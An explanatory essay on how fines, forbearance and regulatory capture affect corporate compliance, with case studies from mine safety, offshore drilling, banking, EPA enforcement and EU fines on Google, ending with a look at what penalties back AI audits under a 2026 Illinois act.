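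The law alone doesn't show which situation a firm is in. Neither does a count of penalties, because Australia's central bank hardly ever used its strongest powers and Alameda County's agency seldom acted against the owners of leaking tanks. It is more useful to look at what happens when a firm refuses to cooperate. If banks do what the central bank quietly asks, it has no refusals to punish and its threat remains intact. In Alameda County, hundreds of owners left their leaks alone for years without facing enforcement, so other owners had little reason to expect it.

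## Can fines deter very large companies?

The owners of leaking tanks in Alameda County could ignore the law because the local agency hardly ever acted. A very large company may ignore a law even when a fine is certain, because the fine costs less than complying. In July 2026 the EU fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on how the largest online platforms must treat other businesses (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). This was the largest total for one company under that law (South China Morning Post, *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury*, 2026), but it was less than Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in on an average day.

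Whether a fine deters a company depends on how large it is compared with the gain from breaking the rule, and on the chance of punishment, so turnover is a poor guide. A company that gained €1 million by breaking a rule and was fined €890 million would lose far more than it gained, however rich it was.

### How large a fine has to be

Let *G* be everything a firm gains by violating, including extra profit as well as the compliance costs it saves. With *G* in place of the cost of complying, the earlier deterrence formula means that the fine has to satisfy

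*F* > *G* / *p*

If a practice earns $100 million and the regulator punishes one violator in four, the fine has to exceed $400 million to deter the practice. A fine equal to the gain would leave the firm $75 million ahead on average.

A different aim is to make the firm bear the damage it does. If *h* is the harm, Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, give the right fine as

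*F* = *h* / *p*

If the fine equals the harm divided by the chance of being caught, the expected fine equals the harm. A firm that gains more than the harm it causes will still violate, and in this framework it should, because a factory may do $1 million of damage while making something worth far more. The fine should also include the cost of imposing it. In an example by Polinsky and Shavell, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the regulator catches half of all polluters, and imposing a fine costs $3,000. The right fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the $3,000.

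Basing a fine on the firm's gain leaves little room for error, even though the gain seems the natural basis for conduct that a law means to stop altogether. Polinsky and Shavell (1994), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, point out that even a small underestimate of the gain can lead a firm to do great harm. Suppose a violation earns $10 million, does $100 million of harm, and is always punished. If the regulator bases the fine on the gain and guesses 5 percent too low, the fine is $9.5 million, and the firm commits the violation because it still makes $500,000. With the same error in a fine based on the harm, the firm would face a $95 million fine and wouldn't commit the violation.

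### Why detection can't make up for a low cap

Many laws set a maximum fine. Suppose the maximum is $100 million, and three firms stand to gain different amounts from the same violation.

| Gain from violating | Fine needed if 10% of violators are punished | Fine needed if 50% are punished | Fine needed if all are punished | Chance of punishment above which the capped fine deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
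| $20 million | $200 million | $40 million | $20 million | 20% |
| $80 million | $800 million | $160 million | $80 million | 80% |
| $500 million | $5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | None |

Even if a regulator audited the third firm every day and punished it without fail, the firm would still come out $400 million ahead. The expected penalty can't exceed the cap, because *p* can't be greater than 1. Better audits can deter the first two firms, but some other consequence is needed to deter the third.

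A cap on fines also rules out the cheapest way to deter violations. In the basic model, a regulator saves money by catching few violators and fining them very heavily, because raising a fine costs almost nothing compared with catching more violators. With a cap, it has to catch more of them to deter as effectively. Once a firm faces the maximum fine, further damage doesn't increase what it has to pay.

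A $100 million cap on each violation may hardly limit the total fine if the law counts every day or every affected customer as a separate violation. If the cap covers a whole course of conduct, the table applies.

### When the harm is greater than the company

Liability can also deter too little when a firm would owe more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person will treat the accident like one that costs $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. Shavell notes that even a large enterprise could face this problem, for example if a drug with bad side effects exhausted its assets.

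A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to avoid dangerous activities and too little reason to be careful when it undertakes them. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. To illustrate the second problem with invented numbers, suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. A safety system costing $800,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $5 million of expected damage a year. But because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million in assets, the system would reduce its own expected loss by only $500,000 a year, so the utility won't buy it.

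A rule based on fault works better. If the utility is liable only when it lacks the safety system, buying the system removes its whole expected loss of $1 million, which is enough to cover the system's price.

Audits let the regulator act even earlier, by penalising the missing safety system before anything goes wrong. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a penalty for a dangerous act can be far smaller than a penalty for the harm, because it only has to match the expected harm. In the example, if inspectors always notice that the system is missing, the right penalty is $5 million a year, which the utility can pay, though it could never pay $1 billion. This is a good argument for auditing firms that could cause a catastrophe, but it still requires someone with the power to impose the penalty.

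Governments can also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds drawbacks in both. Asset requirements can exclude firms that should be allowed to operate, and insurance can make firms less careful if the insurer can't see how careful they are.

### How a fine becomes a price

Under the harm-based formula, a fine is meant to work as a price. In other settings a fine can become a price by accident, as in an experiment described in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks, six centres, picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) for arriving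 ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

Late arrivals at these six centres averaged 8 a week before the fine, 16 while it was in force, and 19 in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. At the other four centres, the average fell from 10 to 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations but could not tell which was right. The first is that the fine gave parents new information. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst outcome was 10 shekels. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, but after the fine they saw it as a service they could buy.

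The daycare result doesn't carry over easily to corporations. The fine was less than the price of an hour's babysitting, parents knew that staff would always notice lateness, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced it. In later online surveys by other researchers, people given the same scenario said that fines would make them less likely to be late. The explanation that fines weaken a norm also applies only where people felt obliged to comply in the first place. Braithwaite's nursing home managers did, but a company that was already weighing costs has little sense of obligation for a fine to weaken.

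The explanation that fines convey information seems more relevant to large companies. When a regulator fined one paper mill, other mills learned that it was willing to punish, and violations fell. Lateness rose when daycares in Haifa began fining parents for late pickups, because parents learned that the punishment was mild. A fine may therefore weaken deterrence if it is smaller than firms had feared, which makes the first fines under a new law especially important.

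### What very large fines have done

Fines on the biggest technology companies have varied widely as a share of turnover.

| Fine | Amount | Approximate share of a year's worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Google, EU competition law, 2018 | €4.34 billion, later cut to €4.1 billion | 4% |
| Facebook, US privacy order, 2019 | $5 billion | 9% |
| Meta, EU data protection law, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1% |
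| Apple, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | €500 million | 0.1% |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | €200 million | 0.1% |
| Google, Digital Markets Act, 2026 | €890 million | 0.25% |

The last figure follows from *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), which puts the €460 million search portion of the fine at 0.13 percent of Alphabet's turnover. Commission sources gave the newspaper Ara a slightly lower figure for the total fine, 0.22 percent.

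Share prices can't show whether a fine changed a company's conduct, so the Facebook case doesn't prove that enormous fines don't work, though it is often cited as proof. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion for what it said were violations of a 2012 privacy order. Facebook's shares rose by almost 2 percent when news of the settlement leaked in July 2019. But the company had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the share price already reflected the fine. The rise suggests that investors had feared worse, perhaps restrictions on how Facebook used data. It doesn't show that the fine did the company no harm.

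In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had also failed to comply fully with the 2019 order. Meta disputed this. If the allegation is right, a fine of 9 percent of turnover did not secure full compliance, although Meta might have complied even less without it.

The Commission has also fined Google more than once for the same kind of conduct. In 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). The search part of the 2026 decision again concerned Google favouring its own services, including shopping, hotels and transport. The 2026 search fine was less than a fifth of the 2017 fine, although the Commission says that it took recurrence into account. The comparison isn't exact, because the two cases fell under different laws. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M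 Under EU Digital Markets Act* counts the two 2026 fines as Google's fifth and sixth competition penalties, bringing the total to €10.38 billion.

Repeat offences are weak evidence that fines fail. A company with dozens of products and a team of regulators watching it will be found in breach more often than a small one, even if it is equally careful with each product. A better question is whether this fine could have outweighed the gain. Rijo dates the search breach from March 2024, so the €460 million fine covers 28 months and comes to about €540,000 a day. Leaving aside legal costs and lawsuits by rivals, if favouring its own services earned Google extra profit of more than about 0.06 percent of Alphabet's turnover over that period, the practice would have been profitable even if Google had known from the start that it would be caught. The Commission announced no estimate of the gain, so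 we can't say whether it was that large.

Google changed its conduct, much of it before the fine. It removed a flight-search unit from its results page, started testing new ways of presenting its own services, and introduced new terms for app developers on June 30, about three weeks before the decision. The Commission called some of this substantial progress. The changes are consistent with a company responding to a threat, but they took more than two years, and Google kept whatever it earned in the meantime.

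### Larger fines and fines that recur

Turnover-based fines have no fixed cap. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or about €35 billion for Alphabet. The Commission fined Alphabet roughly one-fortieth of that, so the legal limit did not keep the fine low. Political pressure may have played a part. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* that the fine came while the US president was threatening retaliation. EU officials denied that trade tensions had affected the timing.

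The main objection to basing fines on turnover is that turnover has little to do with either the gain or the harm from a violation. A fine of 10 percent of turnover could ruin a supermarket chain with a 2 percent margin, because it equals five years' profit, but barely deter a software company with a 30 percent margin, for which it equals four months' profit.

Very large fines also make auditors' mistakes more expensive. Suppose auditors wrongly clear 20 percent of the violators they examine and wrongly condemn 10 percent of the firms that comply. Complying then lowers an audited firm's chance of being fined from 80 percent to 10 percent, so its incentive to comply is 70 percent of what it would be under perfect audits. The regulator can raise fines to make up for this, but then wrongly condemned firms pay more too. Polinsky and Shavell warn that firms may respond by taking excessive precautions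 or giving up useful activities, which economists call over-deterrence.

Google told Android Authority that removing direct links to travel booking to comply with EU rules had led to far fewer bookings and lost tourism revenue (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*). Google has an interest in saying so, and some of those travellers may have booked through other sites. But if rich search results really are better for users, a heavier fine would push Google further away from offering them.

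Daily penalties come closest to matching a continuing gain. If Google doesn't comply within 60 days of the decision, the Commission can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover, or roughly €48 million a day. That is about 90 times the search fine averaged over each day of the breach. At that rate, the penalties would exceed the whole €890 million in under three weeks. This power could produce the "recurring fines that make compliance the better deal" that Johannes Reck, who runs the travel company GetYourGuide, asked for.

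The weakness is that someone has to decide when the company has complied. Google can offer a partial change, and the penalty doesn't start while the Commission studies it, which can take months. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reported that Google would probably avoid further fines because regulators were pleased with its progress. Google's products also change in the meantime. The finding did not cover the AI-written summaries that Google now shows in search, and Google and the Commission were still discussing how the rules would apply to them.

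**Surrender of profits** takes away what the company gained from the violation, so the company's size doesn't matter. On its own it deters too little, because a firm that only has to give back its profit when caught can't lose by trying. At a 50 percent chance of detection, a violation that earns $10 million still earns $5 million on average. Surrender works best when detection is nearly certain or when the firm has reported itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency's policy for companies that report their own violations follows this logic. The main objection is that the regulator has to work out what the company would have earned had it obeyed the law, and if it underestimates the gain, the company keeps part of it.

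### Penalties that don't depend on the company's money

**Personal liability** targets the people who make the decision. In theory, fining managers instead of the firm may change nothing, because the company can reimburse them, but it can't serve a prison sentence for them. Polinsky and Shavell see a case for prison when employees could do far more harm than they could pay for, since a firm can control its staff only through money. The threat of jail is one reason to believe the American paper mills' reports of their own discharges. The FTC's 2019 order required Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter, and a false certificate could have led to personal penalties. The FTC's later allegations suggest that this wasn't enough to ensure compliance, though they don't show that any certificate was false.

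Personal liability also carries a high risk of over-deterrence. A manager who could go to prison for approving a product, but would get only a small share of its profits, may reject products that would do far more good than harm. In a large company, it can be hard to prove who made the decision, and the blame may fall on someone junior.

A court or settlement can impose an **outside monitor**, who stays with a company for years and checks whether it keeps its promises. Facebook's 2019 order provided for an independent assessor, whose findings of gaps in the privacy programme were part of the FTC's case in 2023. But a monitor is another kind of auditor, and still needs a court or regulator to act on the findings. The monitor's independence is also a problem if the company chooses or pays the monitor, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors.

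**Orders to stop selling** cost a company more the more sales it would lose, and caps on fines don't limit that cost. They also prevent further harm even if the company never responds to incentives. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation, and show that, unlike a deterrent fine, it doesn't have to be larger when detection is unlikely. The best evidence for these orders comes from much smaller firms. For example, the Gujarati plant that kept ignoring its inspectors acted soon after each closure order.

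A regulator can close a textile factory without much disruption to anyone else, but closing a search engine or withdrawing a widely used drug would hurt millions of customers, and the company knows this. The Commission ordered Google to end particular practices but left its search engine running. Some critics want the Commission to force Google to sell its advertising business. Measures like these could cost even Alphabet more than it gained, but it is harder for a regulator to use such measures when more people rely on the company.

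## What happens when regulators see violations and do not act?

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to use a power it has against a violation it knows of. Regulators have good reason to hesitate before shutting down a search engine, but they also leave their powers unused against ordinary mines, oil platforms and banks. Forbearance can be sensible, as when New Jersey gives firms 30 to 90 days to fix a minor violation. But firms can also learn from it that they will face no consequences, just as other paper mills learned from one mill's fine that they might be penalised too.

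### How a threat wears out

Firms judge a regulator partly by its record, so each known violation that goes unpunished lowers the penalty they expect. Suppose complying costs a firm $30,000 a year, the fine is $500,000, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching a violation in any year. The firm doesn't know what share of findings the regulator punishes. It starts by guessing one half, as if it had seen the regulator punish one violation and ignore another. After it has seen *n* more violations go unpunished, its estimate is

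1 / (2 + *n*)

In this invented example, the expected penalty starts at $50,000 and the firm complies. Two unpunished violations lower its estimate of the chance of punishment to a quarter and the expected penalty to $25,000, so it stops complying. After eight unpunished violations, the expected penalty is $10,000, and the regulator would have to punish the next three violations in a row before complying was cheaper again. Real firms probably give more weight to recent events, as the American paper mills seem to have done after a single fine.

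Unpunished findings also accumulate, because a firm that faces no penalty for leaving them open will fix whatever is cheap and leave the rest. Inspectors who expect managers or lawyers to downgrade a serious finding may write a milder one to save trouble, which gives anyone who later reads the file less reason to act. This is hard to measure, since nobody records the findings that inspectors decide not to write, but official investigations of mining and offshore drilling describe pressures that would encourage inspectors to soften their findings.

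### Why regulators hold back

Regulators sometimes have good reasons not to act. A regulator with too few staff has to choose its cases, and a firm that is already making repairs may need more time rather than a fine. Closing a mine costs its workers their wages. A public order against a bank can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which could cause the failure the regulator wanted to prevent. Firms also have a right to contest findings, some of which are wrong, and a backlog of appeals can delay penalties for years.

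Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to defend, and it can happen without bribery. Offshore oil inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico had often worked in the industry and had relatives who still did, according to the Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010). One inspector arrived at a platform and found that the company had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer. He told the company he couldn't do the inspection with his brother there.

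Outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons applies, because all of them leave the same record of findings without penalties. It helps to ask whether the firm has a deadline and what happens if the firm misses it.

### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), had repeatedly cited the mine for serious violations. Its operator, Massey Energy, challenged most of them, according to a newspaper report quoted in ProPublica's *Lack of Leadership by Mine Safety Regulators Put Miners at Risk*.

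A 1977 law gave MSHA a strong power against repeat offenders. The agency could issue a notice that a mine had a "pattern of violations". After that, each time inspectors found another serious violation, the operator would have to withdraw miners from the affected area until it was fixed. This form of escalation gets around the problem of small fines because the mine loses production while miners are withdrawn.

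After the explosion, an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), found that no mine had ever come under this regime. MSHA took nearly 13 years to write the rules. It finished them in 1990 and included two restrictions that the law did not require. It would warn a mine before issuing a notice, and it would count only final citations, which excluded any that the operator was still contesting.

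Some commenters on the draft rules had warned that operators would respond by challenging every serious citation. Under the screening criteria that MSHA adopted in 2007, an underground mine needed more than 20 final serious citations in two years to qualify. A hypothetical mine with 60 serious citations could contest 45, leaving 15 that counted. If the appeals took long enough, it would avoid qualifying even if it eventually lost them all.

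For 17 years after 1990, MSHA's district offices each screened mines in their own way and never put one under the regime. The 2007 criteria came with a computer program that searched for repeat offenders. MSHA had run it five times by September 2009.

| Stage | Number of mines |
|---|---|
| The program flagged the mine | 89 |
| MSHA sent a warning letter | 68 |
| District managers recommended a pattern notice | 9 |
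| MSHA enforced the notice | 0 |

Of the 21 flagged mines that got no letter, ten were passed over because of quotas. MSHA's managers had limited each field office to one mine in one round and two in the next, because monitoring each mine took a lot of staff time. Of the nine mines that reached the last stage, six got no letter because MSHA's lawyers or the commission that hears mining appeals had changed the mines' citations. The lawyers had reviewed the citations because they expected operators to challenge them, and sometimes advised removing the "serious" label. MSHA gave one mine's new owner more time, and let off two others for reasons such as their training programmes.

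The warned mines could also delay reinspection by submitting an improvement plan. MSHA was supposed to reinspect a mine within 60 days of the warning, or within 90 days of receiving a plan. Plans ranged from one page to more than 80, and MSHA did not approve them or check whether operators carried them out.

Upper Big Branch never received a warning letter because a computer program wrongly left out eight citations. Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010) reports that MSHA's director thought the error made no difference to the accident, since the mine had improved anyway. The director may be right about the letter, which only threatened further action. But the mine might still have been safer if Massey had seen MSHA take that action against other mines.

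Detection was weak as well as enforcement. Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB* reports that MSHA's internal review found inspectors had missed accumulations of coal dust and flaws in the ventilation plan. The review attributed these failures to budget cuts and inexperience, among other things, and concluded that the inspectors' actions did not cause the explosion. An inspector had also collected dust samples at the mine on March 15 that showed a violation, but the laboratory did not finish testing them until two days after the explosion. A greater willingness to punish would not have helped there, because the violation was not detected in time.

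### Deepwater Horizon

Fifteen days after the mine explosion, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior. Its inspectors could order repairs, shut down equipment or a whole facility, and refer some violations for a fine.

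In 2009, the agency's inspectors recorded 2,298 violations and referred 87 of them, about 4 percent, for fines. The agency collected $919,000 in fines that year, or about $400 per recorded violation. The maximum fine was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day running a facility. Imposing a fine could take almost a year, even without an appeal.

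The agency was tougher than its fines suggest, because in the same year it also ordered 121 shutdowns of whole facilities. If each shutdown cost the operator $100,000 (an invented figure), together they would have cost 13 times as much as the fines. A shutdown also gives the operator a reason to fix the violation quickly, since the facility can't restart until the agency agrees that the violation is fixed. Some staff said that recording a violation worked even without a fine, because it damaged the company's record and could affect its insurance.

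The agency was weaker at making sure operators fixed the other violations. It made only 50 follow-up inspections in 2009, and its records gave no correction date for 48 percent of the violations. Most of the inspectors that investigators interviewed said companies pressed them to report fewer violations. Workers would say things like "there goes my bonus". One new inspector recorded several violations on his first day on a platform, and the company complained about his behaviour before he got back to the office. Operators could ask a district manager to withdraw a finding, and an inspector who disagreed had no effective way to object.

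Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico usually knew when inspectors were coming. Fewer than 3 percent of inspections there were unannounced, compared with 92 percent in the Pacific region, according to the Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon*. The Gulf had one inspector for every 55 production facilities, and the Pacific had one for every five. Deepwater Horizon's last inspection, about three weeks before the blowout, was announced and lasted two hours (Oil Change International's *Offshore Safety Inspections Were Compromised*).

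The agency also collected the government's revenue from offshore oil. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the presidential commission on the spill concluded this gave the agency a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011) quotes the commission's co-chair, Bob Graham, as saying that the department lacked the expertise to enforce its rules.

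Much of the regulatory problem behind the Deepwater Horizon blowout was missing rules rather than lax enforcement. The crew misread a pressure test shortly before the blowout, and no regulation required that test, according to the commission's text in Landowner Law's *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). Heavier fines for breaking the existing rules would not have filled that gap. The government responded by abolishing the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and separating revenue collection from safety regulation.

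### Silicon Valley Bank

Enforcement delay is easiest to trace at Silicon Valley Bank because the Federal Reserve published a detailed review of its supervision of the bank. When the bank failed on March 10, 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, 12 of which required immediate attention. The oldest dated from June 2019. The failure cost the US deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's report quoted by beSpacific.

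In 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology. Such a memorandum is an informal enforcement action in which a bank agrees to fix specified problems. The supervisors then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

That November, supervisors told the bank that its management of liquidity risk (the risk of running short of cash) was below standard. They considered downgrading its governance rating to "Deficient-1" but decided they lacked enough support, because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. In May 2022, they found serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit, and they downgraded the rating in August.

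A "Deficient-1" rating creates a presumption that supervisors will take at least informal action, so they began drafting another memorandum. It had to pass through several offices, and officials waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

The review gives several reasons for the delays. After 2018, supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervision staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. The bank had also grown so quickly that it moved to a different supervisory team, which needed time to learn about it.

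Each step was defensible, since supervisors should have evidence for a downgrade and checking a draft with the lawyers is reasonable. But 16 months passed between the liquidity findings and the bank's failure without any enforcement action. Officials in Washington rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

An earlier memorandum might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) listed managers' failure to control the bank's risks first among the causes, and concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was. The planned memorandum would have covered governance and liquidity, but supervisors had underestimated the danger from the bank's concentrated deposits and its investments.

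### Why disasters are poor evidence

All three investigations followed disasters. A search of a regulator's files after a disaster will probably find warnings that nobody acted on, but the files on mines that never exploded may contain similar warnings. The $35,000 cap on fines applied to about 3,100 production facilities and 100 drilling rigs in the Gulf, and almost all of them got through 2010 without a catastrophe. To learn whether leaving violations unpunished makes accidents more likely, researchers would have to compare all the firms that went unpunished with similar firms that faced penalties.

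The investigations are much better evidence of why regulators hold back, because investigators had access to internal records and could interview the people involved. Cases where enforcement changed at many sites at once, for reasons unrelated to any one site's record, are better evidence of how forbearance affects firms.

### The EPA's pandemic policy

On March 26, 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it did not expect to penalise firms for missing routine monitoring and reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. The EPA ended the policy on August 31, after criticism from states, Democratic lawmakers and its own inspector general (Wilner, 2020, *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August*). The policy did not broadly waive limits on pollution (Congressional Research Service, 2020), but a firm has less reason to control its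 emissions if it expects nobody to check them.

*Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) compared counties that had at least six industrial sites on the EPA's register of toxic releases with counties that had one to five. It used daily readings of fine particles from late February to late April. After the announcement, pollution in the more industrial counties was 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre higher relative to the others. The paper reports this as 12 percent in some passages and 9 percent in others.

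The size of the increase is doubtful for other reasons too. The data cover only about a month after the announcement, when lockdowns were changing traffic and industry everywhere. Persico and Johnson accounted for stay-at-home orders and how far people travelled, but their equation for pollution has no term for the weather or other changes that affected all counties over the same weeks. The EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, rejected the study. Persico replied that Wheeler might be partly right about permitted emissions, but that the policy increased pollution overall (Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*).

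Other studies give the finding some support. In California, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability* found a possible effect of the policy on the oil industry, but not enough evidence of an effect on manufacturing. *The Transaction Costs of the Administrative Presidency* found a significant increase in health violations at local government water systems that draw on surface water, as would be expected if firms upstream discharged more waste. The pandemic may also have made it harder for these systems to treat their water, though comparing them with other systems should remove some of that effect.

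The policy's effect on reporting is clearer. Only 325 facilities told the EPA that COVID-19 had stopped them from submitting water discharge reports, but 16,550 filed late or not at all, according to EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute*. Some facilities miss deadlines every year, so the policy can't explain all of these. SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) concluded that the policy seems to have reduced pollution reports, although a slower economy may also have meant fewer incidents to report.

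Recorded violations of the Clean Water Act fell by 20 percent, from about 25,000 to 20,000, but so many reports were missing that the drop is not evidence of better compliance.

### Fewer federal lawsuits since 2025

Federal enforcement against polluters fell much further in 2025, this time without a pandemic. The Environmental Integrity Project counted the civil lawsuits that the Justice Department filed for the EPA in *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump’s Second Term*. The figures for earlier presidential terms come from Reilly (2026), in *Watchdog*, and the other column, on court-approved settlements under the Clean Air Act, from Perkins (2026), in *Enforcement of laws against polluters nearly non-existent in US, analysis finds*.

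| First year of the term | Civil lawsuits | Clean Air Act settlements filed |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's first, 2017 | 86 | 26 |
| Biden, 2021 | 67 | 22 |
| Trump's second, 2025 | 16 | 1 |

The EPA disputes that enforcement has collapsed, saying it concluded more civil cases in fiscal 2025 than in any of the previous nine years. Earthjustice's *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement* replies that the EPA's data show the lowest number of concluded court cases. Both claims can be true, because the EPA settles many cases without going to court. The agency has also shifted its attention towards imports, and blocked more than 1.6 million pounds of illegal pesticides that year (Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*). These seizures may protect the public, but they do little to deter a refinery from exceeding its permit.

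These figures measure what the government did, and it is too early to infer much about how polluters responded. Among paper mills, the effect of a fine took more than a year to fade, so firms may still have been reacting in 2025 to penalties from before the change. State agencies can also bring their own cases. If some states make up for the federal decline and others don't, researchers could eventually compare plants in the two groups of states. They would need pollution measurements that don't depend on firms' reports.

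### Mine safety after 2010

After Upper Big Branch, MSHA tightened enforcement. It announced new criteria for identifying mines with a pattern of violations (*Robert C. Byrd Mine Safety Act* (2010)). By 2012, according to the Department of Labor, it had also put senior officials in charge of pattern cases and given inspectors software to identify the most flagrant violations. Upper Big Branch's former security director was convicted of lying to investigators and ordering the destruction of evidence.

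A fall in injuries after these changes would not show that tougher enforcement had caused it. MSHA changed many things at once, and the explosion gave every mine operator a reason to be more careful.

MSHA's quotas before the explosion offer a more useful comparison, though a small one. Because of staff shortages, the quotas left ten mines that the computer program had flagged without a warning letter. MSHA later reported that eight of the ten had reduced their rate of serious violations anyway. District managers recommended a pattern notice for nine of the 68 mines that did receive a letter, which suggests that most of the other 59 had improved enough to avoid one.

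The letters may therefore have achieved little. A mine that the program flagged after two unusually bad years would probably have improved without a letter. But the comparison is rough, because warned mines had to cut their rate of serious violations by 30 percent or reach the national average, while MSHA counted any reduction at the ten unwarned mines as an improvement. Managers may also have used their limited quota of letters on the worst mines. And because MSHA never enforced a pattern notice, the warned operators had little reason to believe the threat.

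## What penalties stand behind an AI audit finding today?

Before 2010, US mine regulators had a strong power against repeat offenders and never used it. AI regulators' powers are newer and, in the United States, much weaker. They apply to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only Illinois requires these companies to undergo an independent audit, and it doesn't require the first audits until 2028.

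### From a finding to a fine in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This is the company's own account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

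Every year, an outside auditor must check whether the company has met the requirements of Section 10 of the Act, which include following its own framework. The auditor reports any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

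Section 25 lists what the attorney general can sue over:

- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about the framework
- failing to have the audit done
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow the company's own framework

Neither an adverse audit finding nor ignoring the auditor's recommendations is on the list, so a finding can lead to a fine only if it is evidence of something that is.

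Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the auditor finds that the company released a model without the test, the company has broken its framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million. If the auditor instead finds that the company ran the test but gave the safety team no authority to delay a release, the report has to cover that weakness. But unless the company promised otherwise in its framework, it can leave the weakness uncorrected without risking a fine.

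The company can also easily deal with the first finding by dropping its promise to run the test. The Act requires frameworks to cover ten topics but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Having to justify the change in public may discourage the most blatant backtracking. Even so, precise promises expose a company to more fines than vague ones, because an auditor will struggle to show that a company broke a promise to take reasonable precautions.

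### What the attorney general gets to read

A company can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version while the frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards. Some of the most serious findings would be easy to justify redacting. For example, a finding that a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are easy to steal is useful to thieves as well as to regulators.

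The Act entitles state officials who ask for the report only to a redacted copy. The attorney general might obtain the full version by subpoena. Legislators seem to have expected this, because they exempted any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests. But officials would first have to suspect that the redactions hid something worth pursuing.

Another weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did when auditors were passing plants that exceeded the pollution limit. The Act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to decide that the company has "substantially complied".

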